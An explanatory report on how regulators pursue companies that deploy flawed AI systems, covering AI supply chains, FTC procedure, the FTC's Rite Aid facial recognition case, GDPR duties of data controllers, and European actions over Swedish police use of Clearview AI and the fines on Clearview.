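# Regulatory enforcement against companies that deploy flawed AI systems

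## Who builds an AI system, who uses it, and where the flaw can lie

Shops, banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, screen applicants and look for fraud. When one of these systems makes a mistake that harms people, a public authority can investigate, bring a case and order the organisation to change its practices. This regulatory enforcement usually falls on the organisation that used the system rather than the company that built it.

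A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own activities, whether it bought the system or built it. Often a vendor stands between them, adapting a developer's model to a particular job and selling the result. People in the field call this arrangement a supply chain, where "upstream" means closer to the making of the model and "downstream" means closer to the people its use affects. Some texts use different terms. EU law uses "provider" for developer, while the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the last firm.

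AI supply chains are less orderly than the word "chain" suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify relationships between organisations in over 13,000 public documents, and mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations. An organisation is frequently upstream of one partner and downstream of another. The map is incomplete because the search started from 36 large model companies and public documents don't cover private deals.

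### A shop and its chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, one that many other companies adapt to different tasks. A vendor pays for access to the model and turns it into a customer-service chatbot by writing a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every customer's question). The vendor rents the chatbot to retailers and connects it to each retailer's returns policy and order records. A chain of appliance shops puts the chatbot on its website under its own logo.

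The chain gives customers 60 days to return unopened goods. On day 40, a customer asks the chatbot whether she can still return a $300 coffee machine. The chatbot replies that the limit is 30 days, so she keeps the machine, and as far as she knows she has dealt with only one company.

One company can also fill all of these roles. Cen and colleagues list OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. *The AI regulatory and enforcement landscape* (Rossen, Haldin and Feinstein, 2026), a slide deck by OpenAI's policy counsel and two lawyers from the firm Davis Polk, makes a related distinction between OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, and products that other firms build on its models, such as the legal assistant Harvey. If ChatGPT gives somebody bad advice, OpenAI built the model, adapted it and offered it to the public. If Harvey gives a lawyer bad advice, OpenAI supplied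 the underlying model, and the lawyer's client may not know that OpenAI was involved. Whether OpenAI counts as a deployer therefore depends on the product.

### Three places for the flaw

The 30-day figure may come from a fault in the model. Language models sometimes generate confident statements with no basis, called hallucinations. Perhaps 30 days was the most common returns period in the model's training text, and the model reproduces it even when its input contains the chain's correct policy. The developer had the best chance of finding a general tendency like this, because it could test the model on thousands of documents before release, and only the developer can retrain it. The vendor could have noticed the error and worked around it, for instance by having ordinary software copy the number straight from the policy file. The chain could have noticed too, but could do little except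 complain or cancel.

A flaw in a model update can also spread to countless products further down the supply chain when organisations communicate poorly, according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025). Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) similarly write in *Mapping AI Policy* that applications can inherit security holes from the model they are built on.

Alternatively, the model is fine and the vendor adapted it badly, for example by loading last year's policy or reusing a system prompt written for another retailer with a 30-day limit. The developer could not have caught this because it never saw the chain's policy. The vendor or the chain could have caught it before launch by spending an afternoon asking the chatbot fifty questions with known answers. The chain would have had more trouble finding the cause. As *Position is Power* (2025) explains, each organisation in a supply chain can add its own system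 prompt and change the model's behaviour significantly, often without the others knowing.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners who build software on other people's models, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The practitioners generally knew the risks, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially early on, when they prepared a project and chose a model. They also struggled with poor documentation. The samples of practitioners are small, and most of the evidence is self-reported. Actual practice may be worse, since people seldom understate their own diligence.

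Finally, the chatbot may be serviceable and the fault may lie in how the chain uses it. The chain may have extended its returns period and forgotten to tell the vendor. If the product passes answers to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, the chain may have set that threshold so low, to save on staff, that almost nothing is passed on. Shop assistants with no training on the system might tell customers that the website must be right, and twenty people might complain without anyone reading the transcripts. Only the chain could have found and fixed these problems. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advises businesses to test an AI agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges with customers, and correct prompts or workflows quickly when answers go wrong.

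A real failure need not have a single source. The model might fall back on common figures whenever two documents conflict, the vendor might have left the old policy file beside the new one, and the chain might never have checked. Without any one of these faults, the customer would have received her refund. Reed and colleagues think this is typical of AI supply chains. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how other firms will use them. The firms that use the models know the use but may not know the weaknesses, partly because of commercial secrecy. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the full burden on any single party makes it answer for things it doesn't know about or control, but they would still hold the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible.

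### What an enforcement case consists of

Procedures differ between countries and agencies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is a convenient example because it has published an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025).

A case starts with an investigation, which is normally confidential. Letters from consumers, questions from Congress or a newspaper article can prompt one, according to the FTC's guide to its competition work. In consumer cases, the agency's main tool is the civil investigative demand, an administrative subpoena it uses to collect evidence before any lawsuit. The company must hand over documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. It can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and they can ask a court to enforce it. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*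 (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint setting out the charges. Most consumer charges allege either a deceptive or an unfair practice. A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The 30-day reply looks like deception because it was false and cost the customer $300. The definition does not require intent to mislead.

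The company may settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order without admitting liability. The FTC then takes public comments, usually for 30 days, before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the case, an administrative law judge hears it. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also skip its own procedure and ask a court for an injunction.

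An FTC order changes a company's behaviour by forbidding the practice, and it can also require further steps, such as corrective advertising, the example given in the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority*. A first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices usually brings an order and no fine. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and a federal court sets the amount. British law is harsher on this point. The CMA warns businesses that a breach of consumer law could cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and that they may also have to compensate customers.

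US states have their own consumer laws, and their attorneys general can sue a company directly in state court. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. They want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions. The cases are at the complaint stage, so the claims are still allegations.

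In a private lawsuit, by contrast, the customer sues for her own loss and has to find the evidence, the lawyer and the money herself. Few people would do that over a coffee machine, even if the chatbot has misled ten thousand others in the same way. Curl and Rozenshtein count this among the weaknesses of relying on lawsuits after the event, because many harms are too small for any one victim to litigate but large when added together. A regulator can add them together, compel documents before it files anything, and obtain an order that governs the company's future conduct. But it decides which cases to bring, and the customer cannot make it bring hers. According to FTC guidance, individuals and businesses cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. Even if the agency wins, she may not get her $300 back. After an administrative order, the FTC must go to court for refunds and show that a reasonable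 person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

### Why regulators start with the deployer

The customer complains about the shop because it is the only company she knows. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that users often have limited visibility of what lies upstream. The regulator therefore starts with the shop, which also has the transcripts, complaints and refund records. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that regulating deployers such as the shop gives officials the most context about a harm and lets them use real-world data to check whether a requirement is reducing it.

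Existing law also binds a retailer that uses an AI system, because misleading people about refunds was already illegal without an AI statute. The CMA says a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. In the United States, the agencies for consumer protection, hiring, medicines and road safety can likewise apply their existing powers. Blaming the developer is harder, because a general-purpose model ends up in many settings its maker never envisaged. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that it may be unfair to hold the maker responsible when one application fails.

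Ordinary enforcement also needs a defendant whom officials can identify and who is within their jurisdiction. The chain has shops in the customer's town, but the developer may be on another continent, or may have released the model for anyone to download and have no contract with anyone involved.

Even when the responsible company is easy to identify, it may not be held accountable. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that having identifiable responsible parties was not associated with greater accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer drew few or no formal responses. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the database consists of incidents reported in the media, and a "response" in it means that a company publicly acknowledged the incident,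 not that it was penalized.

Starting with the deployer makes sense for a regulator, but it may not fix flaws that originate with the developer. If the regulator wins against the chain, the chain might correct the policy file, raise the threshold and pay someone to read transcripts. That is probably enough if the fault lay with the chain or the vendor. If it lay in the model, other vendors' chatbots will keep giving customers the wrong number until someone gives the developer a reason to fix it. The chain might do so by demanding guarantees from its supplier or moving to a rival. It might equally be one small customer among thousands, with no say over the terms and no way to pass on the cost of the case. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which weak safety rules for downstream firms alone can lower safety, because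 the developer can leave the work to them.

The US actions of October 2026 directly targeted two frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These actions only partly test the question. The states' lawsuits are mainly about ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public itself, so the states are suing OpenAI largely as a deployer. The coffee-machine case is harder because the developer is two companies away from the customer.

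## The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition software, which compares faces in camera images, to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops. The software often picked out the wrong people, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. Customers dealt only with Rite Aid, which had bought the software and not made it itself. The FTC sued the company in a federal court in Pennsylvania on 19 December 2023 (FTC, 2023).

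The two sides settled immediately, so no court has ruled on the facts. Rite Aid did not admit the allegations. In a statement reprinted by Progressive Grocer, the company said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of shops. The account below is therefore the FTC's, though much of it draws on Rite Aid's own alert records, contracts and internal presentations.

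The case began with a Reuters investigation of Rite Aid's cameras, published in July 2020. The FTC opened its inquiry the same year, according to *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Rite Aid had been under an FTC order since 2010 for failing to protect customers' personal information, and the inquiry started as a check on whether it was complying. Rite Aid says it dropped facial recognition before the FTC began investigating, which may be consistent with the FTC's claim that the company did so only on learning that press coverage was imminent.

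### From a photograph to an accusation

Rite Aid, or vendors acting on its instructions, built a watchlist of people it suspected of committing crimes in its stores, and added others from police notices. Each entry, called an enrollment, held a picture and any information the company had about the person. The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes photographs of a video monitor. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. It generally kept entries indefinitely.

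Cameras then photographed everyone who came in. The software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for the strength of the match. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their work phones. The alert generally included both pictures and an instruction, but not the score. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

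Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, although they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The FTC also found evidence of false matches in the locations of alerts. Over five days, one enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same person that nobody could plausibly have made the journey. Another 5,000 or more came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Distance alone is weaker evidence, since people can travel that far, but Rite Aid employees complained about these alerts too.

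### Applying the unfairness test

The FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, so it had to allege all three parts of the unfairness test: substantial injury, no reasonable way for consumers to avoid it, and no benefit that outweighed it.

The injury is the best documented part of the FTC's unfairness claim. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their children and colleagues, and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. Other customers had to leave without buying medicine. The FTC counted humiliation and damage to reputation as injuries, along with lost purchases. The unfairness test also covers conduct that is merely likely to cause injury, which helps the FTC when a company's records are too poor to identify the victims.

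The injury also fell unevenly, though the evidence is less direct than the FTC's publicity suggests. The FTC said when it announced the settlement that the system was more likely to produce false matches in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group (a "plurality") than in plurality-White areas. The complaint contains no count of false matches by area, but the claim can reasonably be inferred from the system's confidence scores. Low scores more often meant a false match, and alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, as were alerts for enrolments with typically feminine names. Rite Aid also used facial recognition mostly outside plurality-White areas. About 80% of its shops were in plurality-White areas, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where White people were not the largest group, so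 even a system that was equally accurate everywhere would have wrongly accused more people in those areas.

Rite Aid's secrecy made it easy for the FTC to argue that customers could not have avoided the injury. The company did not tell customers about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them to customers or the media. Shoppers who did not know about the system could not go elsewhere to avoid it. Even a warning sign would not have fully solved the problem for customers who had to collect a prescription.

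The FTC addressed benefits in one sentence, asserting that they did not outweigh the harm, and gave no estimate of the theft that the cameras prevented. If the case had gone to trial, Rite Aid could have argued that catching thieves keeps prices down and shops open. The FTC could have answered that it had not charged the company with using facial recognition as such, only with using it "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk of false matches. On that reading, the relevant benefits are what Rite Aid saved by skipping those steps, mainly the cost of testing and training, and the FTC could much more easily show that the harm outweighed them.

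The three-part test comes from the FTC Act and is much older than the FTC's policy statement on biometric information (data about the body, such as face images). A company in Rite Aid's position might also object to the timing of that statement, because the FTC published it in May 2023, almost three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off, and Mayer Brown thinks the agency's conclusions rest on the factors in it. But a company could have known without the statement that ejecting innocent customers could injure them.

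### Why a good matcher still raises false alarms

A shop's facial recognition system scans many people to find a few, so it produces many false alarms even when the software rarely makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, suppose the cameras make 1,000,000 scans, of which 100 are of people on the watchlist. If the system catches 90% of the listed people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones.

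The system therefore raises 90 true alerts, while the remaining 999,900 scans produce about 1,000 false ones. Only about one in twelve of the roughly 1,090 alerts is correct. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its product clears 99.9% of innocent customers, yet an employee who acted on every alert would confront the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect, because the share of correct alerts depends on how rare the targets are as well as on how good the test is.

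The supplier and the shop both influence these numbers. The shop decides how many cameras to install and whom to list, which largely determines the million faces scanned and affects the hundred that belong to listed thieves, though it can't control which thieves come back. The 90% detection rate and the 0.1% false alarm rate depend on both companies. The supplier's algorithm determines how well the tool can tell faces apart, but the match threshold trades missed thieves against false alarms, and Rite Aid chose its threshold in consultation with its vendors. Blurred enrolment pictures make both rates worse.

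The length of the watchlist matters too, because the software compares every customer with every entry. If each comparison has a small chance *f* of a false match and the list has *N* entries, the chance that an innocent customer matches somebody is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. With 20,000 entries, one error in 20 million comparisons would produce false matches for 0.1% of customers. If each shop checked only the 2,000 entries most relevant to its area, the same software would wrongly match 0.01%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and real ones cluster around bad pictures, but a shorter list still produces fewer false matches.

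| Change to the example | Who can make it | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Better algorithm, a tenth of the false matches | Supplier | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly matches 0.02% | Shop, with the supplier's advice | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| A tenth of the watchlist in each shop | Shop | 90 | 100 | 47% |
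| Trained staff who reject nine in ten false alerts | Shop | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The shorter list keeps all 90 true alerts only if thieves return to shops near the one that listed them. On these assumptions, the shop can achieve as much by shortening the list or training staff better as the supplier can by making the algorithm ten times better. All three together would leave about one false alert and 90 true ones.

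Rite Aid did not track false matches, so nobody can work out how many there were. A picture that employees in the Bronx uploaded on 16 May 2020 had set off over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total in that period. The total must therefore have exceeded 20,000 in about two months. More than 99% of the alerts for the Bronx picture came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them and marked every one of those "Bad Match".

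### Flaws of the tool and flaws of its use

Some of the faults were in the products, which raised many false alerts. The original vendor's software could not record whether an alert was correct. The FTC noted that many facial recognition products produce more false matches for Black, Asian and female faces, but it did not test whether Rite Aid's did. Reuters had heard of similar problems from staff. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, reported that the original system had high error rates and returned hundreds of matches for blurry photographs, and that an employee in a Black neighbourhood of Detroit said it did not recognise Black people well.

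Most of the failures in the complaint concern how Rite Aid used the products. It had rules for enrolment pictures, such as requiring even lighting and a neutral expression, but regularly broke them. An employee told a vendor that most images from Rite Aid's cameras were of inadequate quality, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that employees had received it. The materials covered how to navigate the website and add people to the list, but mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. Nobody taught employees how to compare two faces. When alerts told employees only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing. They were also supposed to confirm a customer's identity by calling out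 the name in the database, but most entries had no name.

Rite Aid did not monitor results either. It adopted a newer product that let employees mark bad matches but did not enforce its rule requiring them to. Enrolments stayed active after hundreds of wrong alerts. When the company's staff proposed expanding the programme after a trial in a few shops, the only risk they listed in their presentation was "media attention and customer acceptance".

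Testing for accuracy falls between the two groups. Any weakness in the algorithm came from the vendor, but Rite Aid could have discovered it by asking for test results or counting false alerts during the trial. It did neither. When it changed vendors, it already knew about the false matches but again obtained no evidence of accuracy. A retailer probably can't measure error rates by race and sex as well as a specialist can, but it can require those figures before buying.

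In one incident, the system wrongly matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake. Alerts generally showed both pictures on their phones, so looking at the alert would have revealed the error.

The FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, so it did not have to prove which faults came from the software. Under this theory, a deployer is liable whether it buys a bad tool without checking it or misuses a good one. This makes deployers easier to bring a case against than suppliers. The agency can also win such a case without anyone finding out how bad the tool was.

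### What Rite Aid agreed to

The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also covers other automated biometric systems, such as voice or gait recognition used to flag suspects. In its guidance to businesses on the case, the FTC said Rite Aid would need solid proof of accuracy before using one. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), Rite Aid would have to test for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability, separately and in combination. The company would also have to repeat its tests every year in conditions close to those of real use, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks.

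Rite Aid had never given customers notice. It would have to put up clear signs, tell people in writing when it enrolled them or acted against them because of an alert, and answer their complaints in writing. It would also have to delete any new biometric information within five years.

The provisions on suppliers deal with data security. Since 2017, Rite Aid had passed personal information to more than 420 outside service providers, and the FTC alleged that it often vetted them by telephone, kept no proper record and signed contracts with few or no security requirements. In 2020 and 2022, outside assessors had warned the company about gaps in its vendor checks. Rite Aid now had to run a full security programme covering its vendors, submit to independent assessments and have its chief executive certify compliance every year. The vetting process that the FTC described covered vendors' security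 but not whether their products worked, so a vendor with good security could have passed even if its facial recognition system did not work.

Rite Aid paid no fine, although the alleged breach of its 2010 FTC order could have exposed it to civil penalties. The FTC instead charged the alleged breach as a second unfair practice and asked for an injunction. Rite Aid's bankruptcy may explain the choice, since a fine would have competed with its creditors' claims.

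The order's most unusual requirement is that Rite Aid destroy the photographs and videos from its facial recognition system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and direct third parties to do the same. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The reasoning is that a business should not keep profiting from models it built or improved with illegally obtained data, as Winters (2024) explains in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*. Winters, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), cites a similar FTC order that required the data broker X-Mode to destroy its location data and any products made from them, unless it obtained consent or made sure that the data were no longer sensitive or traceable to individuals.

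Deletion may be harsher than a fine for a company whose main asset is a model, but its effect on a supplier depends on where the training data came from. If a vendor had tuned its face matcher on Rite Aid's pictures, Rite Aid would have to tell the vendor to delete the tuned version. The vendor, which was not a party to the order, could keep the software it had trained on other pictures. A deletion order against a shop that misused a general-purpose model would usually leave the model unchanged, because the shop would have contributed nothing to its training.

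### The suppliers' place in the case

The FTC charged only Rite Aid Corporation and a subsidiary. It did not name the two vendors, but Reuters had done so in 2020. According to Bitzionis's (2020) summary of the Reuters report, Rite Aid switched in 2018 from FaceFirst, an American-backed company, to DeepCam, which had links to the Chinese government. Reuters found no evidence that Rite Aid's data had gone to China.

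In contract terms quoted in the complaint, the original vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its face matching and disclaimed responsibility for any false identification. Some of its alerts carried a notice that the user bore the entire risk. The replacement vendor described its matches as probable and advised discretion.

The FTC used these disclaimers as evidence against Rite Aid. When a seller will not vouch for a product, the buyer has good reason to test it, but Rite Aid went ahead without asking any questions. The disclaimers could not have protected the vendors from the FTC, because a contract between two companies doesn't bind a regulator.

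There was an argument for charging the vendors, who operated the system on Rite Aid's behalf, helped to choose the threshold and in some cases created the watchlist. At least one knew about the errors, because a Rite Aid executive reported that a single enrolment had caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day. But the vendors worked at Rite Aid's direction and had no say over whether an employee called the police, and the original vendor had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph was not useful. The complaint doesn't explain why the FTC didn't charge them. The order did not prevent either vendor from selling the same product to another retailer on the same terms.

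### After the order

Judge Kelley Hodge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the FTC sued. It filed again in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). CVS, Walgreens and other competitors bought pharmacy assets from more than 1,000 of its stores (Retail TouchPoints, 2025, *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores*). The ban was meant to last until 2029, but Rite Aid operated stores under it for about 19 months, and had stopped using the technology more than three years before the ban began.

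From the start, the case's main value was as a warning to other companies. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, described the order's requirements as a baseline for a comprehensive algorithmic fairness programme. John Davison of EPIC hoped the case was "just the beginning of a trend".

By December 2026, few similar FTC cases had followed. The closest concerns Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department about Snap's deployment of its My AI chatbot and the resulting risks to young users (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). The FTC did not publish the complaint or identify the maker of the underlying model, so the case is at best a partial match for Rite Aid's. Snap replied that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence" (Reuters, *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use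 of AI chatbot*, 2025). The FTC voted 3–0 to sue Rite Aid but was divided over Snap. Two commissioners, neither of whom had been in office for the Rite Aid vote, publicly opposed the referral (Los Angeles Times, *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, 2025).

The Snap inquiry also grew out of a check on compliance with an older order, a 2014 settlement. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the FTC finds it easier to examine a deployer it already supervises. A retailer with no such history might escape notice unless a journalist took an interest.

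The agency has since acted against sellers over false claims about AI, as in its 2026 orders against Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms, and has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. As for companies that deploy AI, Doerer (2026) reported in August, in *The FTC is turning its sights on personalized pricing*, that the agency was seeking comments on prices that companies tailor to individual customers. This request is not an enforcement case.

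According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), West Virginia's attorney general sued Snap in state court on 5 November 2026, alleging that the company released its My AI chatbot to minors after only a short period of testing and misled families about its safety. The allegations are unproven. Like the Rite Aid complaint, the lawsuit accuses a company of deploying an AI system without first finding out how it behaved.

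## Data protection authorities and the duty of the data controller

The FTC based its case against Rite Aid on harm to customers and the company's failure to take precautions. A European regulator examining the same cameras would first have asked which organisation decided to collect images of customers' faces, and why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, calls that organisation the data controller. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both laws place most duties on the controller.

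In the coffee-machine example, the chain of appliance shops is the controller because it chose to answer customers with a chatbot and let it read their order records. The vendor that runs the chatbot for the chain is a processor. If the developer only uses the customers' messages to return replies, it is also a processor, working for the vendor. Processors must keep the data secure and work under a written contract, but the chain has to justify the whole arrangement to the customer and the regulator and can't refer them to the vendor instead.

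Each company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. If the vendor starts training its own products on the transcripts, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes the controller for that training.

Data protection law covers only information about people, so it does not apply to many AI failures. The chatbot's false statement that returns close after 30 days was about the shop's policy, so a data protection authority would probably have no interest in it. If the chatbot had told the customer that she bought the machine 70 days ago when her order record showed 40, that would have been inaccurate data about her, and the authority could have acted.

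### The duties that catch users of AI

A controller must have one of the GDPR's six lawful bases before it processes personal data. Companies that use AI mostly rely on consent, on the need to carry out a contract, or on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Using biometric data to identify someone requires a further justification, such as explicit consent. A company in Europe that used facial recognition without telling its customers, as Rite Aid did in the United States, could not claim that they had consented.

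Data controllers must also keep personal data accurate, and this duty can extend to what an algorithm concludes about a person. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian business €2.5 million over the software that managed their riders. Foodinho's system scored riders and decided who got first pick of the working hours. The Garante found that the company had not ensured that the results were accurate and had given riders no proper way to reach a human being or contest a decision. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024.

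If processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must write an impact assessment before it starts. The assessment must set out the planned processing, whether it is necessary, what could go wrong and how the controller will prevent that. Rite Aid's presentation would have been a poor impact assessment because it listed only one risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way, as a refused loan or a lost job would. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. The controller must also tell people that it makes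 such decisions and explain the logic behind them.

A controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator can win by showing that the paperwork does not exist, without finding anyone who suffered harm. This makes cases against deployers much easier than they are under the American unfairness test, where the FTC had to allege substantial injury.

### Swedish police and a free app

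Clearview AI's product lets us compare what happens to a supplier with what happens to its customer. The American company collects photographs of faces from social media, news sites and the rest of the open web. When a user uploads a picture, the software compares it with the collection and returns a list of web addresses where the same face seems to appear. The company markets this mainly to law enforcement. By the time Privacy International, a London campaign group, wrote *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, the database held more than 10 billion faces.

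Clearview is a data controller because it decided to build the database and how to build it. When a police officer uploads a suspect's photograph for police purposes, the police force is the controller for that separate processing.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, learned from press reports in February 2020 that Swedish officers might be using Clearview's facial recognition app, and the police confirmed it. Six employees of the national operations department had used the app, five of them in real cases, to identify victims of suspected child sexual abuse and unknown people in organised crime investigations. Officers in the southern region had also used it, for child abuse cases and for tests on pictures from an internal police portal. The police used the app from autumn 2019 to 3 March 2020. In February 2021 IMY fined the police authority 2.5 million kronor, or about €250,000 according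 to IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*.

The police appealed against the fine. They argued that only a handful of some 33,000 people had tried the free app, without asking their managers, and that no organisation can ensure that every employee gets everything right. They said the force had guidelines, compulsory security training and a rule that staff could use only phones and tablets issued by their employer, and that the use stopped at once when its data protection officer advised against it. They also argued that management could not have assessed the risks beforehand because it had never heard of the app.

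On 30 September 2021, Stockholm's administrative court rejected the appeal entirely (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021). It agreed with IMY that the police were the controller even though they had neither provided the app nor approved its use. The court found three breaches of the Criminal Data Act, a separate Swedish statute that covers police work and imposes duties much like those of the GDPR.

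The force had not taken suitable measures to make sure its processing was lawful. It had plenty of guidelines, but none dealt specifically with biometric data, and some still referred to laws that Sweden had since repealed. The police had begun rewriting their training to say that staff may not use outside apps without a legal assessment, and the court took this as a sign that the old training had been inadequate. (That is a little hard on the police, since it gives an organisation a reason not to improve its training while a case is open.)

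The court also could not conclude that the police's use of biometric data was absolutely necessary, as the law requires of them. Although a face comparison can surely be indispensable in some child abuse cases, as the police argued, nobody had made a legal assessment in advance, and the force could say little about how its staff had used the data or how long Clearview kept them. Finally, the police had not done an impact assessment, and the court found no exception for employers who didn't know what their staff were doing.

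No one alleged that Clearview's app had identified the wrong person, and the court did not need to decide whether the software worked well. By the same logic, an office would be responsible if its staff pasted customer files into a free chatbot, whether or not the manager knew.

The penalty reflected Clearview's conduct as well as the police's own carelessness. The court thought the potential harm was large partly because the app compared the pictures with masses of personal data that Clearview had taken unfiltered from the open internet. IMY also ordered the police to tell the people whose data they had uploaded, where secrecy rules allowed, and to get the data erased from Clearview as far as possible. The police could ask Clearview to erase it, but they had no control over the company's servers.

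### The fines on Clearview

In May 2021 Privacy International and allied groups complained about Clearview to the data protection authorities of Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. These authorities, and later the Dutch one, concluded that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting facial images of people in their countries, and ordered it to stop and delete the data.

| Country | Target | Penalty | What came of it |
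|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2021 | Police | SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) | Administrative court upheld it in full |
| Britain, 2022 | Clearview | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Italy, 2022 | Clearview | €20 million | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Greece, 2022 | Clearview | €20 million | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | Clearview | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order | Unpaid in April 2025 |
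| Netherlands, 2024 | Clearview | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for non-compliance | Unpaid in April 2025; Clearview did not object in time to appeal |

The EU penalties on Clearview total about €96 million, nearly 400 times what Sweden fined its police. The total rises to about €101 million with the maximum Dutch non-compliance payments. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025 and appeared not to have deleted the data.

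The reasons are mostly practical. Clearview has no office or assets in the EU. It never appointed a European representative, as the GDPR requires of foreign companies it covers, so nobody in Europe is obliged to receive the regulator's letters. Greece sent its decision to New York through diplomatic channels, and the consulate reported in September 2024 that no company representative had come to collect it. Italy tried the same route and got no answer. In 2025 one of the Garante's commissioners was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

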